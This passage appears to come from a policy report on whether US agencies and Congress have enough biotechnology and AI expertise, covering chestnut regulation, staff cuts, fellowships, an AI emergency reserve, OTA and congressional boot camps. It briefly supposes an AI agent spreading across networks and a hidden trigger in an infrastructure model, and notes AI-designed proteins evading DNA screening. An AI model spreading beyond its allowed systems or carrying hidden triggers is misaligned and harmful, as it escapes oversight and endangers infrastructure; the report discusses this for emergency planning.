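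The EPA evaluates the tree under its pesticide rules because the OxO gene protects against a disease-causing fungus. It had not finished its review when APHIS announced its decision. SUNY-ESF wants an exemption on the grounds that the enzyme does not kill the fungus. The EPA therefore has to decide whether a tree that tolerates a pest without harming it contains a pesticide. That question is partly legal, but reviewers have to understand how the enzyme works before they can answer it. The FDA does not have to approve the tree, but the college has also made a submission to the agency.

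Specialists do not know enough to predict how large numbers of these trees would change a forest over a century. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described the gap in *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017). Laboratory tests mostly measure harm to individual organisms, and earlier assessments mostly looked in and around farmed fields, but an organism released into the wild can affect whole populations across a landscape. Another ecologist on the staff would help APHIS identify the missing data but could not supply it.

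An ecologist at APHIS who foresaw trouble might not be able to act on it. APHIS ends its review when it finds that a modified organism is unlikely to be a greater plant pest risk than its ordinary counterpart, because it then has no further jurisdiction. As of 2016 it also had no authority to reassess an organism after releasing it from the rules. If Gailmard and Patty's model is right, officials with so little discretion will have little reason to learn about anything beyond plant pests.

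### The National Academies' warning

The National Academies' committee expected many more biotechnology products within five to ten years, including some of a kind regulators had not seen before. It concluded that the staffing, expertise and resources of the EPA, the FDA and USDA "may not be sufficient". The cautious wording is appropriate because the evidence was largely the number of in-house experts and the agencies' replies to a request for information. The committee also found that the number of people available for regulation unrelated to health had fallen in some cases between 2011 and 2015.

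The committee was more definite about the skills that agencies would need. Regulators normally assess an engineered organism by comparing it with a familiar relative, but an organism built largely from synthetic DNA, or a community of engineered microbes, may not have one. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, could reduce a species' numbers faster than ecological change normally happens. It could also mutate or spread to another species. Assessing these risks takes people who can model populations and express a risk as a range of probabilities. Agencies had seldom done this in the limited set of assessments that the committee examined.

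Its main remedy was to sort products by familiarity and complexity. Agency staff could handle an approved protein in a new crop alone, while a gene drive would go to outside experts and the people it might affect. This would save scarce reviewers for the hard cases. NSCEB's staff made much the same proposal in 2026. But sorting also takes expertise, because a reviewer who mistakes a new microbe for a familiar one will not send it to the outside experts most likely to notice the danger.

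The committee was right about the numbers, at least for microbes. APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026), a presentation by the agency's biotechnology office, reports that the office permitted 65 different modified microorganisms in fiscal year 2021 and 2,434 in fiscal year 2025. The workload grew much less, with applications somewhat more than doubling, because one permit can cover many microbes.

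### Fewer reviewers, faster decisions

The biotechnology office's staff then fell from 81 in fiscal year 2025 to 62 in fiscal year 2026, a loss of 23%. APHIS as a whole lost 1,377 people to the resignation offers of early 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine (2025). The office introduced three new employees for fiscal year 2025, all in leadership or administrative posts.

The health department dismissed 3,500 FDA employees on 1 April 2025. Officials said the cuts would spare product reviewers and inspectors. The cuts removed policy staff who write guidance and project managers who keep companies informed about their applications, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025). Many reviewers left anyway, and the FDA put the loss at a fifth of its review staff during 2025 (Gingery, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff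 Lost In 2025*, 2026). *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) gives net losses for fiscal year 2025 of 1,093 people at the drugs centre and 224 at the centre for vaccines and other biological products, both of which had grown the year before.

Bass reports in *President’s Budget Jeopardizes American Biotech Leadership* that the FDA's veterinary centre, which regulates engineered animals, dismissed about 140 people in April 2025 and took several dozen back temporarily. Bass also reports that the EPA moved 130 staff into its chemical safety office to work on a backlog of 12,000 pesticide registrations. The transfer added reviewers without any hiring, but Bass, who wants faster approvals, warned that the EPA's research might suffer and that the new reviewers would need proper training.

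Most of the published figures show no slowdown in decisions after these losses. In fiscal year 2025, APHIS took an average of 28 days to tell developers whether its rules covered their organism, down from 61 the year before. Average permit times each fell by two days, to 20 days for moving an organism and 45 for releasing one. The FDA Group, a consultancy, summarized an Endpoints News analysis in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which reports that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new drugs and biological products approved in 2025.

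These figures do not show that the missing staff were unnecessary. APHIS's rules changed at the same time, because a federal court struck down its newer regulations in late 2024 and forced it to return to the old ones. APHIS also shortened the time allowed for decisions like the one on the chestnut from fifteen months to six, partly by dropping a separate environmental analysis. Its answers to developers had been getting faster since 2017, long before the cuts, and they involve no risk assessment. The share of permits issued on time fell from 98 or 99% to 95 or 96%.

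The drug figures cover only approved products, so they leave out any drug still waiting after its deadline at the end of the year. BioSpace's *FDA Misses Another Deadline Amid Staff Exodus, Structural Disruptions* describes one late decision, on a treatment for the rare disease Barth syndrome, but one case is weak evidence about the trend. The figures also stop in September or December 2025, when many applications would still have been under review by people who started on them before the cuts.

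Review speed is a poor measure of expertise, because a reviewer who understands less may ask fewer questions and finish sooner. In Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*, the former FDA official Richard Pazdur acknowledged that the agency had tried to hire again but argued that the qualifications of the people who left mattered more than their number. Janet Woodcock, another former official, expressed a similar worry. Both may be biased in favor of their former colleagues, and nobody has published a comparison of reviewers' errors before and after the cuts that would show whether they are right.

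Better procedures can partly make up for a shortage of staff. In late 2023 the APHIS biotechnology office completed fewer than 20% of one kind of review on time. According to Bass, the office cut its average first response time by 145 days within a year, with about the same number of people.

### Who pays for the reviewers

Unlike CAISI, the FDA collects user fees from companies. In return, it promises to meet review deadlines that it negotiates with industry every five years. This table uses figures from GAO's *FDA’s Oversight Responsibilities* and counts staff as full-time equivalents.

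| Product area | Share of funding from fees, 2023 | Staff, 2008 | Staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 66% | 2,996 | 7,542 |
| Vaccines and other biological products | 47% | 1,067 | 1,641 |
| Medical devices | 40% | 1,570 | 2,540 |
| Veterinary medicine and animal food | 17% | 589 | 1,040 |
| Human food and cosmetics | Almost none | 2,614 | 4,024 |
| Tobacco | 100% | 0 | 1,311 |

Fees have clearly helped the FDA's drugs programme, whose staff more than doubled. But they don't explain all the growth in staff, since veterinary staff grew faster than staff for biological products on a much smaller share of fees. The FDA struggled to hire and keep staff for tobacco regulation even though fees fund all of it, and in October 2022 more than 50,000 tobacco products were on sale while they waited for a decision. The FDA also carried out fewer drug inspections because investigators left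 over low pay and constant travel.

The FDA handles engineered crops under its food program, which gets almost no money from fees. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) estimated that fewer than ten of the agency's nearly 20,000 employees reviewed engineered plants and microbes before they reached the market.

Congress could let an AI regulator charge fees too, and the leading developers could easily afford them. But the regulator might become dependent on the companies it oversees. Many manufacturers share the cost of drug reviews, while a handful of companies would pay most of an AI regulator's budget and might bargain with it over deadlines. A charge fixed by law and owed whatever the regulator decided would reduce that risk but not remove it.

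Biology regulators can probably find independent experts more easily than AI regulators do. A public college developed the chestnut, and universities employ many of the plant pathologists, toxicologists and ecologists whom an agency might hire or consult. Conflicts of interest like the one that lost Collin Burns the job of CAISI director should therefore be less common in biology. The older agencies can also compare a new product with decades of past decisions, though the reviewers who knew those decisions best may be among the people who left.

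### What NSCEB shows and what it only asserts

NSCEB's account of the shortage covers more than regulators. Congress set up the commission to review how the country could advance and secure biotechnology, and its twelve members include four sitting legislators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The commission wants at least $15 billion of new federal investment over five years. Its diagnosis may still be right, but it comes from a body arguing for more spending.

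The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Equip the U.S. Government with Necessary Biotechnology Resources and Expertise* cites a 2023 White House report for its best-supported claim, that government, industry and universities have no common way to define biotechnology jobs. Without one, agencies cannot say how many biotechnologists they have or need. This also weakens the commission's claim that there are "very few" biotechnology experts in the federal government. The commission gives no number, and nobody can check the claim without an agreed definition. An APHIS scientist who reviews engineered maize might count as a biotechnology expert under one definition and a plant health specialist under another.

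The commission says that some biotechnology experts at USDA and the health department cannot see classified information that bears directly on their work, and that both departments lack the arrangements to get such information promptly to staff who do have clearance. It gives no figures or source for this. The claim is plausible, because most of what these departments do is not secret. An inspector could test it without revealing anything sensitive by counting the posts that need a clearance and the people in them who have one.

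The commission recommends more biotechnology experts at the State Department, including officers posted abroad, and better training for other diplomats. It does not say how many experts the department already has or identify a negotiation that went badly for lack of one. NSCEB's *Additional Considerations* (2025) is more specific about USDA, which had one person to coordinate biotechnology across the whole department. That is easy to verify, though it describes a shortage of coordinators rather than of scientists.

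The 2026 staff papers on regulation draw on a survey and on listening sessions with industry, universities and government. Many of the complaints they include about slow reviews come from developers, who know best how long they waited but would not suffer all the consequences if a hurried reviewer approved something harmful.

### Who can judge a DNA screening method

Regulating made-to-order DNA requires expertise in both AI and biology, and government is short of both. Manufacturers check orders against known pathogens and toxins, but AI programs that design proteins make these checks less reliable, because the programs can propose a sequence that looks unlike a known toxin and may still work like one. NSCEB similarly criticised disease surveillance for relying on lists of known pathogens and failing when something new appears.

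Suppose a company tells the government that its screening software catches 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If ten orders in a million are dangerous, the software will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A statistician can work this out and ask who will deal with the alarms. The 95% figure also depends on which dangerous sequences were in the test. If they were all copies of natural toxins, it doesn't measure how well the software catches redesigned ones.

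A better test would include redesigned sequences. It would need someone who knows protein-design software to produce them, a toxin biologist to judge which would probably be toxic, and a software engineer to find out why the program missed any of those. The biologist is needed because failing to flag a harmless imitation is not an error. The finished test would be useful to an attacker, so all of these specialists may need clearances, and the commission's complaint, if true, would matter most for them.

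It is hard to name one US office that has all these people. In 2017 the National Academies described a system divided among several agencies. APHIS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention controlled access to dangerous pathogens, the Commerce Department restricted some transactions, and the health department ran voluntary screening programmes. These arrangements suited a small number of very dangerous products. CAISI has since advertised for someone to evaluate biological AI models, but that person could not run such a test alone. The Energy Department's national laboratories have biologists, powerful computers and long experience of secret weapons work. NSCEB considers their work on biological risks incidental to their main job and thinks they need more authority and money for it. The government could probably put together a good team by borrowing from all of these places, if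 each could spare someone.

Food regulation offers a partial precedent. To check whether a new protein might cause allergies, developers compare its sequence with those of known allergens, often using a public database that the University of Nebraska maintains and other scientists review. Outside experts can point out errors in the list or a matching rule that is too loose. A government that kept its test of DNA screening secret would lose most of that help and have to rely on its own security-cleared staff to find mistakes.

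## Borrowed experts and advisory offices

Governments can often borrow specialists they cannot keep on their permanent staff. Scientists spend a year as fellows in legislators' offices, universities lend staff to agencies, and some reformers want a reserve of AI experts for emergencies. Legislatures also run permanent offices that study technical questions for them. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from the United States.

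### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in the US government as fellows for more than fifty years. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and 4,645 alumni. Assignments last a year, but many fellows seem to stay for another. The programme's director says in *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that 150 to 200 new fellows start each year, which would mean that roughly 80 to 130 of the 281 had stayed on.

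Scientific societies usually pay for the fellows in Congress. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), for example, places its fellow with a member or a committee for a year. Agencies usually pay for the fellows they host, as the foreign aid agency USAID did under a contract with AAAS that ran from 2018 to 2022.

TechCongress, a nonprofit, does something similar for technologists. Its founder, Travis Moore, had struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions while working for a House member. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 people in congressional offices of both parties and pays them for a year. Sixteen more started in January 2026.

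These fellows do whatever their office needs. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the Speaker's office, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She found that seniority and committee seats mattered more than good ideas. A newcomer may spend much of a one-year post learning this.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI and biotechnology. It trains fellows and then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Horizon's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offered shorter placements of 6 to 12 months.

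Other fellowships place experts only in agencies. *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (FedScoop) lists 17 technologists who joined ten agencies for a year in 2026, including two at NIST. *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) advertised one-year, full-time posts in federal offices for experienced AI and cybersecurity professionals.

For engineered organisms, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship* pays early-career professionals $70,000 for six months. Fellows look for future products that no existing review procedure fits, and each scientist ideally works with a lawyer or policy specialist. Fellows are based at the National Academies and have mentors who are current or former staff of USDA, the EPA or the FDA. The fellowship may give an agency a better procedure, but it doesn't provide extra staff to review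 this year's applications.

### How many fellows stay in public service

Moore told Roll Call that two thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service or nonprofits. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review written for donors, reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished stayed in policy or public service, but says it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

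These figures are weak evidence of the fellowships' effect. An engineer who gives up a good salary for a year in Congress was probably already interested in public service, and the organisers then choose the applicants who seem most committed.

The best available comparison covers four other American fellowships, none of them specifically for AI or biotechnology specialists. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts through their public professional profiles. They compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows, using difference-in-differences to adjust for earlier differences between the two groups.

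In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began. However, 57% of the unsuccessful finalists worked in government at some point afterwards. If the same share of TechCongress's unsuccessful finalists went into public service or nonprofits, TechCongress would have changed the careers of about one graduate in ten, rather than two in three.

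Some selection remains even in the comparison with finalists. Some finalists may have missed a fellowship because they had just accepted a job elsewhere. Difference-in-differences can remove lasting differences between the groups, but not differences in their immediate career plans. Some fellowships also let an agency hire the fellow directly at the end, so part of the effect may come from avoiding the ordinary hiring process. Linos and colleagues could not tell which part of a fellowship kept people in government.

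AI specialists might stay less often than these fellows did because they have better offers elsewhere, or more often if slow hiring had kept them out. A job count doesn't measure whether a fellow improved a bill or a safety review. A randomised trial that paired researchers with congressional offices is better suited to that question.

Some fellows leave because the government ends their posts. FedScoop reports that the dismissals of February 2025 included Presidential Innovation Fellows, whose short terms made them easy to remove. The AAAS programme's director wrote in the STPF Alumni newsletter *Mar-Apr 2025* (2025) that the upheaval was also affecting current and incoming fellows.

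### Donors and the fellows they pay for

A congressional office that takes a TechCongress or Horizon fellow gets a full-time specialist at no cost. The drawback is that the donors who fund these fellowships help decide which kinds of expertise Congress has.

Horizon has attracted most of the criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Critics fear that the fellows will draw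 Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now.

Defenders reply that such coverage treats ordinary charitable funding as sinister. The people in the policy world whom Founders Pledge interviewed spoke well of Horizon's placements, but its review also argued for giving Horizon more money. Congressional offices can refuse a fellow, and members can ignore advice they disagree with. These safeguards are weaker if nobody else in the office knows enough to notice slanted advice.

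A test of whether Horizon fellows influence their host offices would compare the bills and hearing questions of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that had none, before and during the fellow's stay. The earlier period matters because offices that already cared about catastrophic risk may have been keener to take a fellow. A fellow's opinions would be weaker evidence, because different groups can hold the same view. Effective altruists tend to favour controls on exporting advanced chips to China, but so do national security hawks, according to the Washington Examiner.

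Older sponsors have interests too. AAAS's chief executive told a House committee in February 2025 that a federal spending freeze was hurting scientists, while AAAS fellows were working across the government. People object less to this, perhaps because they know roughly what a scientific society wants.

### Secondments and part-time experts

Agencies can also borrow staff directly from employers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, explains the rules in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a federally funded research centre or a nonprofit can lend someone it has employed for at least 90 days. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, and a charity may cover the lender's costs. The borrowed person can lead a project but cannot supervise federal employees. Arranging the loan usually takes three to six months and can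 take a year.

Companies, including the frontier AI developers, cannot lend staff under this law. An agency can instead appoint a company's employee as an expert or consultant, with pay of up to about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates. The expert may waive that pay and keep a company salary. But experts may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in when it is short of staff. This is awkward for a body like CAISI, which already employs a few model testers and mainly needs more of them.

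An agency with a critical need can also hire someone for 30 days and extend the job once for another 30. The agency must pay the person's whole salary, but the person can do the work of a regular employee.

The Pentagon has its own exchange programme with companies, and Mahmood wants to open it to AI posts across the government. NSCEB wants agencies to use exchanges more, so that staff who buy, fund or regulate biotechnology can keep up with industry.

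| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | How long | What they may work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS fellowship | A scientific society or the host agency | AAAS or a partner society, with the host | A year, often extended | Whatever the host needs |
| TechCongress | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, with the host office | A year | Staff work in Congress |
| Horizon | The nonprofit, from donations | The nonprofit, with the host | 6 to 12 months (2026) | Staff work in Congress, an agency or a think tank |
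| Loan from a university or nonprofit | Agency, lender or both | Agency and lender | Up to two years, with one extension of up to two more | Most work except supervising federal staff |
| Expert or consultant | Agency, unless the expert waives pay | Agency | No limit if called only as needed | Work that regular staff do not do |
| Critical-need appointment | Agency | Agency | 30 days, renewable once | Almost anything the agency needs |

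The main objection to borrowing experts from companies is divided loyalty. An unpaid expert goes back to the company afterwards and may own its shares. The conflict-of-interest rules for permanent recruits generally apply to borrowed experts as well. This protects the public but puts people off, since few would sell their shares for a few weeks' work. LawAI suggests barriers that keep borrowed staff away from sensitive information and decisions, and argues that a short appointment gives them fewer chances to favour their employer. But in an emergency, a single piece of advice, such as whether to shut down the employer's model, might matter a great deal.

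### A reserve for AI emergencies

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. LawAI considers an AI-driven national emergency plausible within five years. For example, an AI agent could spread across computer networks, or an attacker could trigger a hidden flaw in a system that runs infrastructure. Most people who could diagnose such a failure work outside government. Keeping hundreds of them on the federal payroll would be very expensive, and they would lose touch with the latest models.

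Under the proposal, an office in one of the agencies would recruit specialists, get them security clearances and train them alongside officials in regular exercises. The specialists would keep their ordinary jobs until the office called them up. During a call-up, they would become special government employees, a legal category for people who serve no more than 130 days a year and face somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules. The government would pay them at federal rates or perhaps above, and their regular employers could make up any gap with their usual pay.

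The Institute for Law & AI found no ideal home for the reserve. The White House has prestige, but a new administration could easily drop the scheme. The Energy Department has many scientists, but emergency response isn't its main job. Homeland Security handles emergencies, but its reputation might deter recruits. NIST has CAISI, which may be too small to take on another large task.

Mahmood proposes a smaller version, a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, with $100 million for a trial at the Pentagon. A reservist who served all 130 days at the top ordinary federal salary for 2025 ($195,200 a year) would earn about $98,000, so the money would pay for roughly 1,000 people, or somewhat fewer after clearances and other costs.

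Security clearances are the most obvious of the four obstacles LawAI lists. A Secret clearance takes several months, and the highest level takes at least six months and often a year or more. Non-citizens, who make up much of the AI workforce, cannot get one. Some agencies also reject applicants over past drug use that other agencies would overlook, and an agency may take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another has granted. Clearing people in advance would deal with the delay, at a little over $5,000 each for Top Secret, but would not help ineligible people.

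Borrowed experts' conflicts of interest continue after their government service ends. MIT's lawyers tell its staff that anyone substantially involved in a matter for the government cannot work on the same matter after returning to MIT. Similarly, a company engineer who helped officials investigate a model's failure might not be able to work on the repair.

Agencies may also lack the people to run a reserve. Personnel staff often cannot judge an AI specialist's skills, and in a crisis several agencies might try to recruit the same few experts.

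The last obstacle, conflicting incentives, looks the hardest to remove. A company or university would most need its best people during the same emergency, and a lender can end a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act at any time. A company whose model caused the emergency, however, would want to send staff, because it would gain from being seen to help and from having its own people involved in the response. Unannounced drills would at least show how many reservists turn up, and how soon.

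Agencies can instead contract for expertise. Choosing a contractor can take up to two years, but once a standing contract is in place, an agency can order work under it within weeks, or a month or two at most. Federal guidance requires an agency to keep enough expertise of its own to evaluate a contractor's work and develop alternatives, so borrowing cannot fully replace in-house specialists.

For biology, NSCEB recommends a standing group of outside experts with security clearances. It would include former officials, who often lose their clearances when they leave, even though the government has already paid for their background investigations.

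### The Office of Technology Assessment

Fellows and reservists serve for a limited time, but Congress once had a permanent body for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees got their scientific advice from the same scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its money. In the 1972 debate on creating OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, concluded that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch was the most important reason for creating the office.

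A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The office studied subjects from defence and energy to health care and space. Outside experts reviewed its full assessments, which usually set out several policy options (Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*). In just over two decades it produced about 750 documents, or some 33 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings.

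In 1995, when OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million, Congress stopped its funding as part of a wider effort to shrink government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* links the decision to a political pledge to cut the number of legislative staff. Closing OTA saved little. It had cost $37 million a year in 2019 prices, about 5% of what Congress gave its audit and research agencies in 2019.

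The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the arguments for and against OTA. Critics mainly argued that it duplicated work that other bodies did or could do. They also said its reports were expensive, arrived too late for legislation and sometimes showed bias, and that it served only a narrow group in Congress. Admirers found the reports thorough and balanced, and credited them with shaping laws on energy, the environment and other subjects.

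The record since the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed counts against the claim that it duplicated other agencies' work. Critics expected bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to take over, but GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. If other agencies had been doing the same work, OTA's closure should have left a smaller gap. The comparison is rough, because OTA's total includes much shorter documents and the National Academies also advised Congress.

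The complaint about speed is harder to dismiss. A thorough, year-long study would describe AI models that developers had since replaced. It could still help with questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how to organise a regulator or how an engineered tree might affect a forest.

OTA's defenders add that it shared its findings with every member of Congress, while the Congressional Research Service (CRS) has to answer only the member who asked (Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*). Confidentiality lets members admit ignorance in private, but both sides of a debate get the same facts when the answer is public.

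Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include it.

### Advice to legislators since 1995

GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress and investigates whether they work, set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. The team had 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140. It writes long assessments like those the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced.

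The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which had 543 employees in 2019, answers members' questions and writes background papers on every subject before Congress. It can respond faster than a team that does full studies, but only a small part of its staff specializes in AI or biology.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works on a smaller scale. It is best known for short briefings, traditionally four pages long, which outside experts check before publication. MPs, members of the House of Lords and outside scientists sit on its board, and doctoral students join it for about three months at a time to write briefings. A busy legislator is more likely to finish a short briefing than a long assessment, but the briefing mostly explains the vocabulary and the main points of dispute, which is not enough for a committee that wants to check a developer's test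 results.

NSCEB wants Congress to strengthen both American offices. It says GAO needs at least 50 more scientists and engineers, about as many people as the whole team had in 2019, to carry out more assessments and improve its technology forecasts. It also wants Congress to give CRS more freedom over hiring and pay, and to write the GAO team into law. Writing the team into law would probably offer limited protection, since OTA's law is still in force but the office has had no money for three decades.

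The commission also supports an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, which would coordinate the existing offices and remind members of them. The idea came from a National Academy of Public Administration study that Congress ordered in 2018. The study did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress was already building up GAO, so its recommendation of a new office is not evidence against reviving OTA.

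Two of NSCEB's cheaper proposals are a twice-yearly fair to match fellows with congressional offices and a fellowship for federal employees who know biotechnology to spend time working in Congress. The second would avoid private donors, but an EPA biologist on loan to a committee that oversees the EPA would have to question the work of past and future colleagues. Congress would also depend on the executive branch for its science again.

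## What AI and biotechnology boot camps teach and what their records show

Fellows usually leave Congress after a year or two, and the permanent staff then have to draft bills and brief members without them. Universities and think tanks run boot camps to teach these staff the basics. The organisers of two courses, both at Stanford University, have published or filed agendas detailed enough to show how staff spend their time there.

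### Three days of AI at Stanford

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) holds an AI boot camp for congressional staff each August. In VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, the organiser Russell Wald traces it to a 2014 course on cybersecurity. Someone on an intelligence committee had told a colleague of his that raising staff from three to five on a ten-point scale of general knowledge would be a service to the nation. The boot camp aims to teach participants what AI can and cannot do and how it affects society. Wald does not ask them to build a model, which he considers counterproductive.

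Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for the latest course, lists 15.5 hours of classroom sessions. About five hours deal mainly with how the technology works, with an hour each on data, chips, safe and robust systems, robots, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Another four cover AI in medicine, schools, government and scientific research, and the other 6.5 cover policy, law, business, energy and security. This division is approximate because several sessions mix these subjects.

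No session is mainly about testing frontier models. The booklet introduces the hour on safe and robust AI with driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft, and the hour on governance touches on government institutes that evaluate AI. Speakers may well have covered more than the booklet describes, but a participant could easily have learned that CAISI exists without learning why a low test score may only mean that the testers did not try hard.

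The course has also dropped its introduction. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024), which sponsors of staff travel must file, the 2024 course opened with an hour on neural networks and other basic concepts. Later that day, it included 45 minutes on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. The House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) lists a 45-minute introduction. The 2026 agenda has no introduction or session on foundation models, and opens with an hour on human-centred AI. Perhaps the organisers found that applicants already knew the basics, though staff who didn't would have had trouble with the hour on chips.

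In 2023 participants also spent three hours in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council about an AI crisis. Stanford's 2025 course description still listed this exercise, but neither that year's hourly agenda nor the 2026 agenda included time for it. An organiser can learn much more about who has understood the material from a simulation than from a lecture, because participants have to use what they have heard.

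### Two days of biotechnology at the Hoover Institution

The Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford, ran its biotechnology boot camp on 19 and 20 February 2026. It had already held a two-day programme in which 20 staff toured five laboratories, and a half-day biosecurity course in Washington for another 20. The February agenda appears in the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026).

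The only general introduction, "Biotechnology 101", lasted half an hour. Other scientific sessions covered AI in biology, how to build DNA, how to build cells from scratch, and what biology might be able to do by 2050. Participants spent more time on national security, competition with China, the workforce and policy than on science. They also visited Antheia, a company that uses biology to make ingredients for medicines, and a university laboratory that studies fungi.

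| Hours on the agenda | Stanford, AI (August 2026) | Hoover, biotechnology (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the technology works | 5 | 3.25 |
| Uses in particular fields | 4 | No separate sessions |
| Policy, law, business and security | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Closing discussion | None | 0.75 |
| Site visits | About 2 | 2 |
| Evening events with speakers, including meals | 6.25 | 3 |

About a third of the classroom time in each course went to the technology itself. That is reasonable for teaching vocabulary but far too little to teach anyone to check a developer's results, and neither organiser claims to teach that.

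The Hoover agenda has a gap like Stanford's. None of its session descriptions mentions how the EPA, the FDA or APHIS reviews an engineered organism, although Congress writes the laws that these agencies apply. An aide who wanted to know why the review of the blight-tolerant chestnut took more than six years would have had to ask about it during discussion.

### Who attends, and at what cost

Stanford HAI's web page for applicants, *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), invites mid- to senior-level staff and excludes fellows. Wald looks for a mix of parties, chambers and committees. LegiStorm (2024), a company that tracks congressional staff, used travel disclosures to count participants for the first three years in the table.

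| Year | Staff | From Democratic offices | From Republican offices | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 | Travel disclosures |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 | Travel disclosures |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | Travel disclosures |
| 2025 | 15 from the House, plus any from the Senate | Not counted | Not counted | House participant list |
| 2026 | 24 | 11 | 10 | Booklet printed before the course |

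The 2023 and 2024 totals each include one person whom LegiStorm did not assign to a party, and the 2026 total includes three committee staff whose party the booklet does not list. Some people listed in the booklet may not have attended.

Stanford HAI (2023) reported 28 participants that year, four fewer than LegiStorm counted, and 76 since the first AI boot camp. It dates that first boot camp to 2019, while LegiStorm dates it to 2022. Both dates could be right if Stanford held one course in 2019 and began the annual series in 2022. That would fit Stanford's total, since 24 people in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023 add up to 76.

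Attendance has not grown since 2022, even though applications rose by 40% in 2023 and Congress has become much more interested in AI. At 24 people a year, Stanford would need about 22 years to train one person from each of the 535 voting members' offices. Attendance has remained fairly balanced between the parties.

Many participants already had relevant experience. The 2026 list includes an aide who had helped write the final report of a House task force on AI. Another publishes weekly updates for Senate staff and could pass on the course material to many people who did not attend. The list also includes an aide to Representative Josh Gottheimer, who in November proposed the bill discussed earlier for 30-day government reviews of powerful models. That aide already handled AI for the office, so their attendance is not evidence that the course shaped the bill.

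Hoover's course was less evenly split between the parties, at least among House staff. The Hoover Institution (2026) reported 20 participants from both parties and both chambers. The House filing lists eight of them. Seven of those eight worked for individual representatives, six of them for Democrats. Hoover had also invited aides to two more Republicans, but those aides are not on the final list. An aide to Republican Rich McCormick attended both this course and Stanford's in 2025.

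The travel is cheap by the standards of government training. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists $51,349 for 24 people, or about $2,140 each. According to later filings, flights, ground transport, hotel and meals cost about $1,600 for one traveller in 2024 and $1,700 for one in 2025. These figures exclude the speakers' time, which must be worth far more, and three days of each participant's salary.

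### Other courses for Congress and the agencies

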